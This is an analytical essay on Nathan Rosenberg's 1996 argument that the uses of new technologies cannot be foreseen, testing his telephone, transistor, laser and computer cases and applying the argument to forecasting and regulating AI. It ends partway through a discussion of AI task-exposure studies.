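# Rosenberg's "Uncertainty and Technological Change" and whether the uses of AI can be foreseen

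## What Rosenberg argued in 1996

Nathan Rosenberg (1927–2015) was an American economist who studied the history of technology. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), he argued that people usually cannot foresee what an invention will be good for, even once they know that it works. Much of the essay describes how inventors, executives or experts close to a new technology misjudged it, with cases on the telephone, radio, the transistor, the laser and the computer. Writers on artificial intelligence have since taken up the argument, because many confident forecasts about AI are about what people will do with a technology that already works.

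Rosenberg joined Stanford University in 1974 and stayed until he retired in 2002. He became known for closely studying machines and the people who built them, while many economists treated technology as a black box. Gavin Wright, a colleague, recalled in Teece's *Roundtable discussion Nathan Rosenberg Memorial Issue* (2019) that the editors of a conference volume dropped Rosenberg's 1963 paper on machine tools, now a classic, because it had no numbers. Another colleague, Timothy Bresnahan, thought that Rosenberg's ideas about uncertainty were perhaps his most important, according to Stanford University's *Nathan Rosenberg, Stanford professor and expert on the economic history of technology*.

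The essay began as a talk at a Stanford conference on economic growth on 3 June 1994, which Stanford News Service covered in *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says*. A Spanish journal of industrial history published a translation the same year, Rosenberg's *Incertidumbre y cambio tecnológico* (1994). Two English versions followed in 1996. One is a chapter in Landau, Taylor and Wright's *The Mosaic of Economic Growth* (1996), the book of the Stanford conference. The other appeared in the proceedings of a June 1996 conference at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, with replies by the economists Joel Mokyr and Luc Soete.

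*Technology and Growth*, Fuhrer and Little's overview of the Boston meeting, explains that economists at the time were puzzled that heavy investment in computers had raised measured productivity so little. Economists also disagreed about how to include technology in their growth models. Rosenberg was surprised that the newest of these models left out uncertainty altogether.

### The thesis

Rosenberg took it as common knowledge that most attempts at innovation fail, and he wrote about the inventions that succeed. He argued that even after someone has shown that such an invention is technically feasible, the people around it cannot anticipate its eventual impact. He thought this was as true of the steam engine two hundred years ago as of the laser. He confined the claim to technologies that went on to have large economic consequences. The claim depends on the difference between a technology's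 capabilities, or what it can do, and its uses, or what people do with it. Someone can know a good deal about a technology's capabilities and still have little idea how people will use it.

Rosenberg opposed the view of Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian-born economist who put the entrepreneur at the centre of economic change. In Schumpeter's account, as Rosenberg tells it, the entrepreneur has to act on limited and poor information, but a successful innovation settles the big uncertainties for everyone else. The firms that follow are "mere imitators", and diffusion, the spread of a technology among users and across industries, is the easy part.

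Rosenberg replied that the questions change at this point, from whether the technology will work to what it is for, who will pay for it and what else it needs. As evidence he cited annual surveys by the publisher McGraw-Hill, in which about 80 percent of companies' spending on research and development went to improving existing products. If followers only had to copy, it would be hard to explain what that spending was for.

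### Ignorance, and why there is no best bet

Economists usually handle uncertainty by attaching probabilities to outcomes. A drug company does not know whether a compound will pass its trials, but it can form a rough estimate from the record of earlier compounds. Rosenberg thought that "ignorance" was a better word than "uncertainty" when it came to the eventual uses of the laser or the computer. He meant that decision-makers have no probability distribution over the possible outcomes that is even slightly informative. This fits his cases, since people cannot estimate the probability of a use that no one has thought of.

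"Uncertainty and Technological Change" argues that we are ignorant about existing inventions as well as future ones. Few would dispute our ignorance of future inventions, which Bresnahan, in Stanford University's obituary of Rosenberg, called our "profound ignorance of that which has not yet been invented".

Rosenberg then argued that a new technology is uncertain in several respects at once, and that we know very little, even in hindsight, about how these uncertainties relate to one another. This difficulty would remain even for someone with decent odds on each separate question. Suppose that a device will pay off only if its engineers make it cheap and another firm perfects a companion device, and that an investor gives each event a 50 percent chance. The chance of both is 25 percent if the events are independent, 50 percent if they always occur together, and zero if one rules out the other.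 With the same two forecasts, an investment that costs $1 million and returns $4 million only if both events happen would be expected to break even in the first case, gain $1 million in the second and lose $1 million in the third.

The investor lacks the joint distribution, which gives the probabilities of the events in combination. Rosenberg concluded that someone without it can hardly count on making a "rational" decision or finding a strategy that is clearly "optimal". His point about optimality is stronger than his point about rationality, because the investor can still sensibly invest a little and wait for news, but cannot calculate a single best course.

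Rosenberg also noted that the technologies surrounding a new invention may keep it within the existing system or may be what makes a new system possible. He declined to say which was more common.

### Six sources of difficulty

The Boston version of the essay sorts the difficulties under six headings, which overlap, as Rosenberg acknowledged. In the Spanish version he had numbered five, with effects on other industries as part of the fourth.

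**Early versions and unknown properties.** New technologies start out crude, and people tend to judge them by their early versions. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences dismissed the gas turbine as an aircraft engine because it expected one to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with just over one pound for piston engines. Within a year, Rosenberg reported, British engineers were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. The committee misjudged what the technology could do, but sometimes a technology already has a capability and people don't yet know it is useful. Doctors first prescribed beta-blockers, drugs that damp the effects of adrenaline, for irregular heartbeat and angina. By the 1990s they were prescribing them for more than twenty conditions, including alcoholism and gastrointestinal bleeding. They had discovered most of these uses only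 after the drugs were in clinical use.

**Missing complementary technologies.** Many inventions have little value in a given use until a second invention, called a complementary technology, arrives. The laser needed optical fibre before it could carry telephone calls. After the dynamo came into use in the early 1880s, electricity grew cheaper and people looked for uses for it. The electrochemical industry, which makes aluminium among other things, emerged almost at once. Electric motors took far longer to become widespread, and it was forty years before electrified factories clearly affected measured productivity. On Rosenberg's account, we can predict that people will search for a complement, but not how long the search will take.

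Rosenberg found that people repeatedly saw a new technological system as a supplement to the one they already had. In the 1830s and 1840s, they thought of railways as feeders to the canals, worth building where the terrain did not suit a canal. He attributed this to the difficulty of imagining a whole system before any of it exists. The benefits of a new system also arrive slowly, because improving one part achieves little while the others lag. Cheaper electricity generation, for instance, could lower customers' bills only a limited amount until engineers had improved the transmission lines.

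Rosenberg argued that some inventions made to solve a narrow problem turn out to have wide uses. British inventors of the eighteenth century built the steam engine to pump water out of flooded mines, and for a long time people regarded it only as a pump. Improvements turned it into a source of power for textile mills and ironworks, then for railways and steamships. In the United States before the Civil War, its main use was in transport. Later it generated electricity, until the steam turbine took over that task and electric power replaced the engine elsewhere. Mokyr, in his reply, compared such histories to exaptation in biology, in which a trait that evolved for one function comes to serve another.

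Economists now call steam, electricity and the computer general-purpose technologies, meaning that they keep improving, spread through most of the economy and prompt further inventions. Rosenberg used the phrase only in passing, but he had a similar test for a major innovation, which was whether it induces further innovations and investments over a wide front. The most important technologies by that test are also the hardest to forecast, since their impact depends on inventions that nobody has made yet. Wright, in Teece's roundtable, traced the idea of general-purpose technologies back to Rosenberg's 1963 paper on machine tools, which described how American toolmakers took their skills from the textile industry to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars.

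**Effects on other industries.** A technology's effects are especially hard to follow when it spreads to a very different industry, where it may have several uses. Rosenberg gives the example of computers in aviation. Engineers used them to design the wings of the Boeing 747, 757 and 767, and to do much of the aerodynamic research that had once required wind tunnels. Airlines used them to sell seats and train pilots. Computers and weather satellites together let airlines route flights around or along the jet streams, which he estimated saved well over $1 billion of fuel a year. He judged that computers had changed air travel at least as much as the aviation industry's own research had.

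**The identification of needs.** A technology has to pass an economic test as well as a technical one. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, flew superbly but cost British and French taxpayers billions of dollars. Somebody has to see what people might want, and Rosenberg thought this took imagination more than expertise. Guglielmo Marconi, the inventor of radio, expected to sell it to steamship companies, newspapers and navies for private messages between points that no wire could connect. David Sarnoff, a Russian immigrant with little schooling, pictured radio bringing news and music to every household, and pursued that vision at the Radio Corporation of America after the First World War. The Walkman, Sony's portable cassette player, needed a good deal of engineering, but batteries, magnetic tape and earphones already existed. Rosenberg thought the breakthrough came when Akio Morita of Sony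 noticed that people might like to have music while they walked.

These last cases fit the thesis less well than the others, because in each of them somebody did foresee the use. The same is true of the home video recorder, which Rosenberg also discusses. Developers in both the United States and Japan saw that households might buy one, but the Japanese firms were confident, from their manufacturing experience, that they could make it cheaply and well enough. Even so, anyone deciding at the time would have had trouble telling Sarnoff from all the people whose equally vivid ideas came to nothing.

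Mokyr added a difficulty that the essay leaves out, which is that people who stand to lose from an invention may try to stop it. Hostile neighbours burned the workshops of John Kay, who invented the flying shuttle for weaving, and of Barthélemy Thimonnier, a French inventor of the sewing machine. Modern inventors worry about regulators and lawsuits. Because such opponents work outside the market, studying costs and customers will not show how far they will get.

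### Competition from older and newer technologies

A forecaster who got all this right would still have to account for improvements in competing technologies. Old technologies often improve fastest when a new one threatens them. Shipbuilders made some of their greatest advances in wooden sailing ships between 1850 and 1880, after the iron steamship had appeared. Better hulls gave more speed and more room for cargo, and labour-saving machinery cut crews by two-thirds. The biggest improvements in gas lamps came soon after the electric light bulb was introduced. Rosenberg suspected that competition was the cause, though he allowed that the timing might be coincidence.

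Newer inventions can also quickly displace recent ones. Communication satellites looked like an excellent investment until optical fibre damaged their prospects in the 1980s. Rosenberg also suggested that magnetic resonance imaging was replacing the CT scanner, which builds up images of the body from X-rays. Hospitals still rely on both, so Rosenberg made a small misjudgement of the same type that his essay describes.

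### The policy conclusion and the evidence

Although Rosenberg said it was not his role to recommend policy, he made some recommendations. He argued that if nobody knows which findings will prove relevant, or to what, an early commitment to one large project is likely to waste money. His examples included the artificial heart and synthetic fuels. He thought governments should commit themselves step by step and deliberately fund a diverse range of research, so that they have alternatives when priorities change or a favoured line fails. He criticised the US government for neglecting other energy sources and energy efficiency while it bet heavily on nuclear power, rather than for making a large bet that went badly.

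Rosenberg thought that private firms' frequent bad bets were not necessarily wasteful, because no one knows in advance what uses a new technology will have. Firms that disagree explore different paths, and he argued that technological progress under uncertainty requires such differences of opinion. Markets also shut down disappointing lines of research quickly, and he urged the United States, which had more than 700 federal laboratories, to do the same.

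This advice would be sound for anyone whose forecasts are poor and who expects to learn more later, even if they are not ignorant in the strict sense. Mokyr liked its spirit but cautioned that society as a whole cannot diversify this uncertainty away, even if a single firm can. He also doubted that "wasteful" was the right word, since a process of trial and selection that stopped producing failures would lose much of its creativity.

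Rosenberg admitted that his evidence was "anecdotal". He defended it by saying that he had deliberately chosen many of the most important innovations of the twentieth century, so that a pattern common to them would be worth knowing about. In the Spanish version, but not the Boston text, he also conceded that studying failed innovations as well as successful ones would yield very different insights.

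Soete replied that historians may take an interest in certain technologies precisely because their effects were so unexpected. If so, Rosenberg's essay suffers from selection bias, because it draws a general conclusion from examples picked because they fit it. Soete said he was inclined to agree with Rosenberg, but first wanted to see a fuller and more rigorous account of the major technologies of the past two centuries.

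## How well the historical examples hold up

Soete worried about how Rosenberg chose his technologies, and the same worry applies to how Rosenberg chose the people he quotes. For each invention, Rosenberg presents someone who missed its uses, but others at the time may have seen them. His four main examples are the telephone, the transistor, the laser and the computer. Historians have studied the telephone closely, and their accounts are quite different from his.

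### The telephone

In Rosenberg's version, both Western Union and Alexander Graham Bell were short-sighted about the telephone. Western Union, which dominated the American telegraph, turned down the chance to buy Bell's 1876 telephone patent for only $100,000. Three years later it agreed to leave the telephone business if Bell's company would stay out of telegraphy. Rosenberg counts Bell as short-sighted because he titled his patent "Improvements in Telegraphy". According to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026), Western Union's president, William Orton, made the worst decision in American business history when he refused the patent.

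The evidence for the offer is thin. Hochfelder (2002), in *Constructing an Industrial Divide*, compared the papers of the two sides. Letters by Gardiner Hubbard, Bell's chief backer and later his father-in-law, suggest that he negotiated with Western Union between October 1876 and December 1877. The letterbooks of Orton and his successor, Norvin Green, contain no record of such talks before February 1878. Thomas Watson, Bell's assistant, first told his version in 1913. The figure of $100,000 was in print by 1910, still more than thirty years after the event. A much-quoted internal memo, in which a Western Union committee calls the telephone "idiotic", is a fabrication apparently first printed in 1968, as Wondermark's *True Stuff* explains from research by Phil Lapsley. Hubbard probably made some kind of offer, and Western Union probably refused it.

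Even so, the refusal does not show that Western Union thought the telephone worthless. Orton told one potential investor that it was a toy, but added that if it had any value, Western Union already owned a prior patent by Bell's rival Elisha Gray. The company bought up competing patents and had Thomas Edison design a better telephone. According to Hochfelder, Green was still insisting in July 1879 on a larger or at least equal share of any joint company with Bell. Western Union gave up the telephone later that year to settle a patent dispute. The financier Jay Gould was also building a rival telegraph company, whose managers saw the value of an alliance with Bell. Wondermark suggests that Orton never imagined how telephones would change everyday life. That is plausible, since he had built his business on short commercial messages, but he could still have seen that there was money in telephones.

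The invention on offer was also poor. According to *A Web Around the World, Part 5*, an online history, voices on the first telephones were faint, and Watson wrote in his journal that the apparatus did not talk distinctly enough for practical use. Early customers leased telephones in pairs, and each telephone could reach only the other in its pair. Hubbard himself doubted in January 1878 that anyone could make an instrument of value under the 1876 patent, and thought that the valuable features were in Bell's patents of 1877. The 1876 patent became so valuable largely because courts in the 1880s gave Bell broad rights over the electrical transmission of speech, so Orton would have needed to predict those rulings as well as customer demand.

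The title of the patent is weak evidence of what Bell expected. He applied for it about a month before he managed to send speech, and its crucial claim covered the transmission of sounds by "electrical undulations". On 10 March 1876, the day he succeeded, he wrote to his father that telegraph wires would one day run to houses like water and gas, and that friends would talk without leaving home (quoted in the Library of Congress's *Today in History*). In an 1878 letter to English investors, he described a central office with wires to every house, office and factory (reprinted in part in Casson's *The History of the Telephone*, 1910). He conceded that the plan was not yet practicable, but he firmly believed that it would come about.

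He had a precedent in local telegraph networks, and someone who knew them could picture a network that carried voices. From the 1860s, telegraph companies had used these networks to carry stock prices and fire alarms, and they went on to develop switching and private lines between homes and offices, as the historian Blondheim describes in Broadband Breakfast's *Telephone's Rise Was Shaped by Courts and Lobbying, Not Just Wires*.

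Bell's backers took longer to see the telephone's value. According to History of Computer Communications, Hubbard and his fellow investor Thomas Sanders at first dismissed the transmission of speech as a toy and told Bell to work on telegraph inventions, where they thought the money was. Hubbard kept pressing Bell to build a machine for sending whole documents by wire, even after seeing a working telephone. He changed his mind in June 1876, when an audience of scientists and dignitaries at the Philadelphia world's fair refused to let Bell go until each of them had tried the telephone.

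The telephone is therefore a bad example of an invention whose use nobody foresaw. People disagreed about its use, and its inventor was right from the start.

### The transistor

The transistor example is the weakest of the four. Rosenberg writes that when the invention became public in December 1947, *The New York Times* buried the news in a column on radio and suggested only that the device might help make better hearing aids. He gives no source for this, and the date is wrong. Physicists at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, first got a transistor to work in December 1947, but the laboratory did not announce it until 30 June 1948.

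Even if Rosenberg reported the newspaper's text correctly, a few lines in a radio column are poor evidence of what the engineers at Bell Labs expected, because they reflect how a journalist and an editor judged the news.

Elsewhere, the essay offers a better argument that the transistor's importance was hard to foresee. Rosenberg says that forecasts for the computer were modest in the late 1940s mainly because computers did not yet contain transistors. The two technologies were complementary. To foresee the transistor's importance, someone would have had to expect computers to become common, which in turn meant expecting a replacement for the vacuum tube. A specialist in either device could therefore have made a sensible forecast that was far too low.

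### The laser and optical fibre

Rosenberg took his laser story from Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for his part in the invention. Townes recalled that the patent department at Bell Labs at first refused to patent the laser. The lawyers said that optical waves had never been important to communications, so the invention had little bearing on the telephone business. Yet the best transatlantic cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once, while the first fibre-optic cable, in 1988, could carry 40,000.

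Townes wrote that the lawyers resisted "at first". His account does not show that the inventors failed to think of communications.

The more telling evidence comes from Theodore Maiman, who built the first laser. In 1964 he told *The New York Times* that a laser was "a solution seeking a problem", according to EIG's *AI*, a think-tank essay. He was exploring uses in medicine and other fields but could not yet point to one that worked. Medicine was a sensible place to look, since surgery did become one of the laser's main uses. Rosenberg argued that the laser was hard to place because it did not obviously substitute for anything that already existed. Maiman therefore lacked the kind of starting point that the telegraph gave Bell.

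Carrying telephone calls by light required glass clear enough to transmit it over long distances. Rosenberg says that optical fibre existed in a primitive form in the early 1960s, when its first significant application was in medical instruments for looking inside the body. The amount of light lost in the fibre explains how it could be useful there but useless for telephones. Engineers measure this loss in decibels. A loss of *L* decibels leaves a fraction 10^(−*L*/10) of the light, so every 10 decibels cuts the light to a tenth.

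Suppose a fibre loses 1,000 decibels per kilometre. Over one metre, roughly the length a doctor needs, it loses 1 decibel and 79 percent of the light gets through. Over 100 metres it loses 100 decibels, and one part in ten billion gets through. In a better fibre that loses 20 decibels per kilometre, one percent of the light survives a full kilometre, while the poorer fibre reaches that level after 20 metres. A telephone company can put an amplifier every kilometre or so, but it would hardly be practical to put one every 20 metres.

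The lawyers would have needed to expect an improvement on that scale to see what the laser could do for their employer. Their stated reason was that light had not mattered to telephones before, and nothing in it suggests that they considered the glass.

Rosenberg cites an excellent 1981 book on the telecommunications industry that does not discuss optical fibre as further evidence of how long people failed to see its use. But he also reports that AT&T began field trials with fibre in the mid-1970s. Engineers had therefore known about the use for years by 1981, and the omission shows only that a well-informed outsider had not yet learned of it.

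### The computer

Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, rejected the idea of a large market for computers, and Rosenberg reports that the prevailing view before 1950 was that a few computers could meet the whole world's demand. Rosenberg then defends Watson. The ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, was more than 100 feet long and needed 18,000 vacuum tubes to work at the same time. If each tube had a one-in-10,000 chance of failing on a given day, and the failures were independent, all of them would last the day only about 17 percent of the time. Few customers would want such a machine, so Watson was roughly right about the computers of that time.

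The defence is fair, but it makes the example one of an error about future capabilities rather than uses. On this reading, Watson misjudged how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become. He might have thought of plenty of uses for a cheap and reliable machine.

Howard Aiken, a computer pioneer at Harvard, made a mistake that fits the thesis better. He said in 1956 that it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine designed to solve differential equations had the same basic logic as one that made out bills for a department store. Aiken clearly knew of the idea of a billing machine, but he missed that one general design could do both jobs, and that the machine he already had was therefore useful for much more than science.

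Rosenberg took the material on both men from "An Unforeseen Revolution", a chapter by the historian Paul Ceruzzi. A chapter with that title is more likely to include people who failed to foresee the computer than people who foresaw it. Rosenberg does not report what the engineers who designed and sold the early machines expected of them, though that would be the natural comparison.

### Selection bias and the record of forecasts

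Soete also asked when, and on what basis, anyone would call a technology major. His question is hard to answer in Rosenberg's favour, because technologies that turned out much more important than people expected are likely to be listed as major for that very reason. Within each case, a historian can also choose which contemporaries to quote, as the telephone shows.

The correct forecasts that survive are a selected sample too. People reprint Bell's letters because he was right. Mokyr thought that past generations had imagined many things, but the wrong ones. Around 1950 many people expected space travel to be common by the end of the century, and many feared that governments would use new technology to control everyone. Few expected the decentralised information and communication that Mokyr saw in 1996. Journalists and reformers had once hoped that the telephone would defeat crime. Other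 forecasters underestimated new technology. In 1939 *The New York Times* predicted that television would never seriously compete with radio, because families had no time to sit and stare at a screen.

When people make so many predictions, some will come true by luck. I don't think Bell's was one of these, because he understood the telephone and could see how existing networks worked.

A better test is to score every forecast on a list made in advance. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright scored the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in time, but about 80 percent of those in computing and communications had. Albright linked this higher rate to long, steady improvements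 in the underlying technologies.

These results are evidence against ignorance in Rosenberg's strict sense, at least for computing, since forecasters who are right four times out of five have some information. They also show that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident in most other fields. But a hit rate covers only the items on the list, so it doesn't measure how many important uses the forecasters never thought to include, and Rosenberg cared most about those.

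### Are some technologies easier to predict?

Albright's figures fit a second objection that Soete had made in 1996. He thought uncertainty differs from field to field. Drug research relies largely on trial and error, whereas chip designers have fairly straightforward engineering goals, such as making components smaller. His example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. He suggested that experts in such a field can say something useful about what is coming, and he pointed to an IBM executive's forecasts about intelligent assistants and electronic banking.

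If Watson's error was to underestimate how much computers would improve, a dependable trend would have corrected it, although he had none to consult in 1949, before the integrated circuit existed. A trend is less helpful in the Aiken example, because a chart of falling costs shows how much computing people will be able to afford, but they still have to work out what to do with it.

Even when engineers have a clear goal, they may not know which design will best achieve it. The Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty* (1996) retells a case from the engineer Walter Vincenti. In the 1930s every American aircraft designer wanted more speed and knew that the landing gear caused too much drag. Some made the gear retract, while John Northrop enclosed it in streamlined covers. Early wind-tunnel tests showed that covers cut drag almost as much, and retraction would have interrupted his unusual wing structure.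 He began to switch to retractable gear in 1934, when aircraft were getting much faster and the remaining drag mattered more. Retracting systems still leaked hydraulic fluid until 1940, when the problem was solved by the rubber O-ring, which its inventor had perfected while working on car brakes.

### What survives

If Rosenberg's thesis is that nobody foresees the uses of a new technology, the telephone contradicts it. His own accounts of radio broadcasting and the home video recorder also fit it poorly, and his evidence on the transistor and the computer is too selective to establish it. The laser is his best example, because its builder was still looking for a use years after it worked, and its major use in telephony depended on glass that did not yet exist.

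The examples support a more modest claim much better, that the right forecast often exists but people with money or authority cannot reliably recognise it. Chauncey Depew, a railway lawyer, did listen to the right forecast, so it is a little unfair to say that such people failed to listen. As he remembered it decades later, in accounts that Wondermark quotes, Hubbard offered him a sixth of Bell's invention for $10,000 in late 1876. Depew was impressed, and sensibly consulted Orton, the best-informed telegraph expert he knew. Orton told him that the invention was a toy and that Western Union would take the business away from Bell if it ever proved to be worth anything. Hubbard won Depew over again, but Orton came to Depew's house that evening and talked him out of it. Depew later reckoned that not investing had cost him at least $100 million. He had heard the correct forecast twice, from a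 man who was trying to sell him something, and the wrong one from an expert who had his own reasons for wanting Bell to fail.

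## Arguments from the essay about AI, and the case for forecasting anyway

Few writers on AI seem to cite Rosenberg's essay directly, although many make its argument. The clearest citation is in Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021), an article on how technologies such as electricity change the military balance. EIG's essay against steering AI makes much the same argument as Rosenberg without mentioning him. So does the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They take their history of electrification from a 1990 article by the economist Paul David, which Rosenberg also used, so some of the resemblance comes from a shared source.

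### Ding and Dafoe on military AI

Ding and Dafoe regard AI as a general-purpose technology and object that scholars of war often treat it as a single weapon, comparable to nuclear arms or the aircraft carrier. They argue that general-purpose technologies strengthen armed forces through many separate applications and through more productive industry, and that the largest effects take decades. They cite Rosenberg on the steam engine's beginnings as a mine pump to show how little anyone can foresee early on. They add that in the late 1940s the US Department of Commerce estimated that about 100 mainframe computers would meet the country's needs.

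They contrast this with nuclear fission, which had few military applications apart from the bomb. Strategists could know about the bomb and still fail to foresee how it would change relations between states. With electricity, people could not have listed the applications in advance. Navies began with searchlights and electrically fired guns, and radio followed around 1900. By 1904 the Russian military was using electronic countermeasures in combat. Radar, which became one of the most important military uses of electricity, arrived more than sixty years after the dynamo.

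Yet the same article mentions people who foresaw much of this. A writer in *Nature* in 1877 saw no apparent limit to the uses of electricity in battle. Bradley Fiske, a young American naval officer, recognised in 1882 how much the navy would need electricity and got permission to spend a year studying it at an electrical plant. Like Bell with the telephone, they had the general idea right, but neither could have described radar.

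Ding and Dafoe conclude that forecasters pay too much attention to autonomous weapons. They expect AI to have larger effects in areas like communications, intelligence and logistics, and in the factories that supply armies. They also predict a long delay. Electricity took about forty years to make a clear difference to productivity. Deep learning, the method behind current AI, took off in the early 2010s, so on the same timetable AI's main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s.

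Even if nobody can foresee the uses of AI, it is still possible to forecast when they will matter, because the delay depends on how long organisations take to retrain people, rearrange their work and acquire complementary technologies. Rosenberg made such a forecast himself. He noted that only a quarter of a century had passed since the microprocessor, compared with electricity's forty years, and suggested that the computer's great economic benefits might still lie ahead. US productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s. Ding and Dafoe's other forecast, that logistics and intelligence will matter more than weapons, is harder to defend on their own premise, since it ranks uses that they think nobody can yet foresee.

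Forecasts of delay also depend heavily on the starting date. If Rosenberg had counted from the ENIAC, the computer would have been about fifty years old when he wrote, and its benefits would already have taken longer to arrive than electricity's did. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge some evidence that the wait for gains from general-purpose technologies has shortened over time.

### One premise, several policies

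EIG uses the difficulty of prediction to argue against steering AI. Some economists want governments to discourage "so-so" technologies, which replace workers but raise productivity too little to create jobs elsewhere. Self-checkout machines are a common example. EIG replies that officials would have to predict whether a given AI system will replace workers or help them, how it will affect productivity, and which later inventions will build on it.

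The essay's main historical example is the mechanical telephone switch. AT&T's switches put many operators out of work, and those who found new jobs often earned less, although later groups of young women found work in other industries. The switches also helped lead to the digital ones in modern networks. EIG concludes that governments should help displaced workers but not try to steer the technology.

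Like Rosenberg in many of his cases, EIG picked a technology that turned out well, which weakens the example. If officials can't tell which AI systems will lead to breakthroughs, they can't tell whether the path that companies choose will lead to more of them. EIG's argument therefore also depends on its premise that the largest AI firms know more than their regulators and could get rules that protect them from competitors.

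Rosenberg would have agreed with part of this, since he valued markets for exploring many paths and abandoning failures quickly. But he also wanted governments to fund a deliberately wide range of research. A government that followed his advice might fund AI research that companies neglect, which is a mild form of steering. Although EIG does not oppose research grants, it objects to choosing among technologies by their predicted effect on jobs.

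Narayanan and Kapoor start from a similar premise and want governments to do more. They argue that the developer of a foundation model cannot know all the settings where others will deploy it, and that AI will create tasks nobody has yet envisioned. Rules based on today's categories may therefore fit badly. For example, if a regulator labels all of insurance "high-risk", the label covers both software that merely reads scanned forms and software that decides who gets a policy.

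Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a policy of resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from harms that nobody predicted. Governments would monitor how people use AI, require reports of failures and protect whistleblowers. They would also strengthen defences at the point of attack. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor favour better email filters against fraudulent emails written with AI, because a model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud. They oppose attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because many products would then depend on the same few models and share their flaws.

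Resilience is the closest of these policies to Rosenberg's advice to keep alternatives open and proceed step by step. But he was writing about how to spend research money, and he mentioned harmful side effects only in passing.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject probability estimates of catastrophic AI risk, because they see no useful set of similar past events to base them on. Yet they treat electricity, computers and the internet as similar enough to AI to predict that it will spread over decades. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this would not show that AI is continuous with past technologies. The reply nevertheless allows that their policy conclusions may be correct for the opposite reason, arguing that if AI is not normal, slowing defensive work while adversaries improve their attacks is especially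 dangerous.

A third response is precaution. *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that any list of a new technology's possible outcomes, good or bad, will be incomplete. Its subtitle refers to "dynamic regulation", but someone more worried about misuse could take the same point as a reason to hold a technology back until people understand it better. Narayanan and Kapoor think precaution suits AI badly because regulators can't identify the risks before deployment, but a supporter of precaution would see that as a reason to wait.

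I think the choice between these policies depends mostly on whether people can undo a mistake. Suppose that releasing an AI system produces a gain of 10 if the system is harmless and a loss of 30 if it is harmful. A small trial beforehand reduces the gain to 9 but reveals any harm early enough to limit the loss to 1. The trial then has a better expected result than immediate release whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 30, so a regulator needs only a rough idea of the odds.

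If nobody can contain the harm once the trial begins, perhaps because people have already copied the system, the trial also loses 30 if things go wrong. It is then no better than immediate release if things go wrong, and worse if they go well. The regulator has to choose between release and refusal, and refusal is better if the chance of harm is above 1 in 4. A regulator who can't say whether the chance is 5 percent or 50 percent can't tell which to choose.

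Rosenberg's advice works in the first situation, which covers most of his examples. A government can stop paying for synthetic fuels, for instance, and lose only the money it has spent. His essay offers much less guidance about irreversible harms.

### Forecasting capabilities

Forecasters can accept much of Rosenberg's argument and still try to predict what AI will be able to do. Capabilities sometimes follow steady trends, as they did in computing, where Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were most accurate.

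Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how this idea developed among people who expect AI to transform society. In 1983 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, argued that technology was certain to bring about a radical transformation, even though nobody could yet predict the technical route to it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later argued that each technology improves rapidly and then levels off, but a new one takes over, so overall progress stays exponential.

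Such trends can mislead. Fisher and Severini also discuss the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction in the 1900s. He predicted that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Past growth is a guide only while its causes continue, so a forecaster needs some reason to think they will.

People can also make forecasts from very little information. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) summarises an attempt to estimate when people will build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks). The estimate uses only how long people had been trying, how much effort they had put in, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. It ignores the technical details of AI.

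The simplest version of this reasoning is Laplace's rule of succession. It assumes that before the first attempt, every yearly chance of success between zero and one was equally likely. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success within the next *m* years is then *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). If the effort began in 1956, there had been 65 years of failure by 2021, and the chance of success by 2036 was 15/81, or about 19 percent. After 2,000 years of failure, the chance over the next fifteen years would be under 1 percent. The analysis Karnofsky cites adapts such methods to AI and gives a best guess of 8 percent by 2036.

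People can reasonably dispute the starting assumption, which largely determines the probability. Still, the probability is somewhat informative, so a forecaster who uses the method is not ignorant in Rosenberg's sense. The method works because the forecaster has described the event in advance. It can't give a probability for a use that no one has thought of, because there are no past attempts to count.

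### AI as a substitute for human work

The best argument that people can foresee AI's uses, as well as its capabilities, starts from Rosenberg's remark that the laser, like electricity, did not obviously replace anything. But developers build much of AI to do work that people already do, so a list of human tasks is a first list of AI's uses.

The field's founders described their goal this way from the beginning. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed the Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the founders hoped to make significant progress with ten people in two months. They were far too optimistic about the time, but language and problem-solving did become central to AI.

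The proposal names capabilities but doesn't say who would want a machine to use language, or for what. But if an employer already pays someone to translate contracts, there is demand for translated contracts. The substitution argument therefore removes much of the difficulty that Rosenberg called the identification of needs. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, reasoned similarly in 2014. In a passage that Ding and Dafoe quote, he said that the business plans of the next 10,000 startups were easy to forecast: "Take X and add AI."

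Economists and AI researchers have quantified this reasoning in task-exposure studies, which estimate how much of each occupation's work AI could speed up. An influential early example is *GPTs are GPTs*, which Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues published in 2023. In the title, "GPT" stands for both "general-purpose technology" and "generative pre-trained transformer", the type of model behind ChatGPT. The four researchers used O*NET, a US government database that divides about 1,000 occupations into more than 19,000 tasks.

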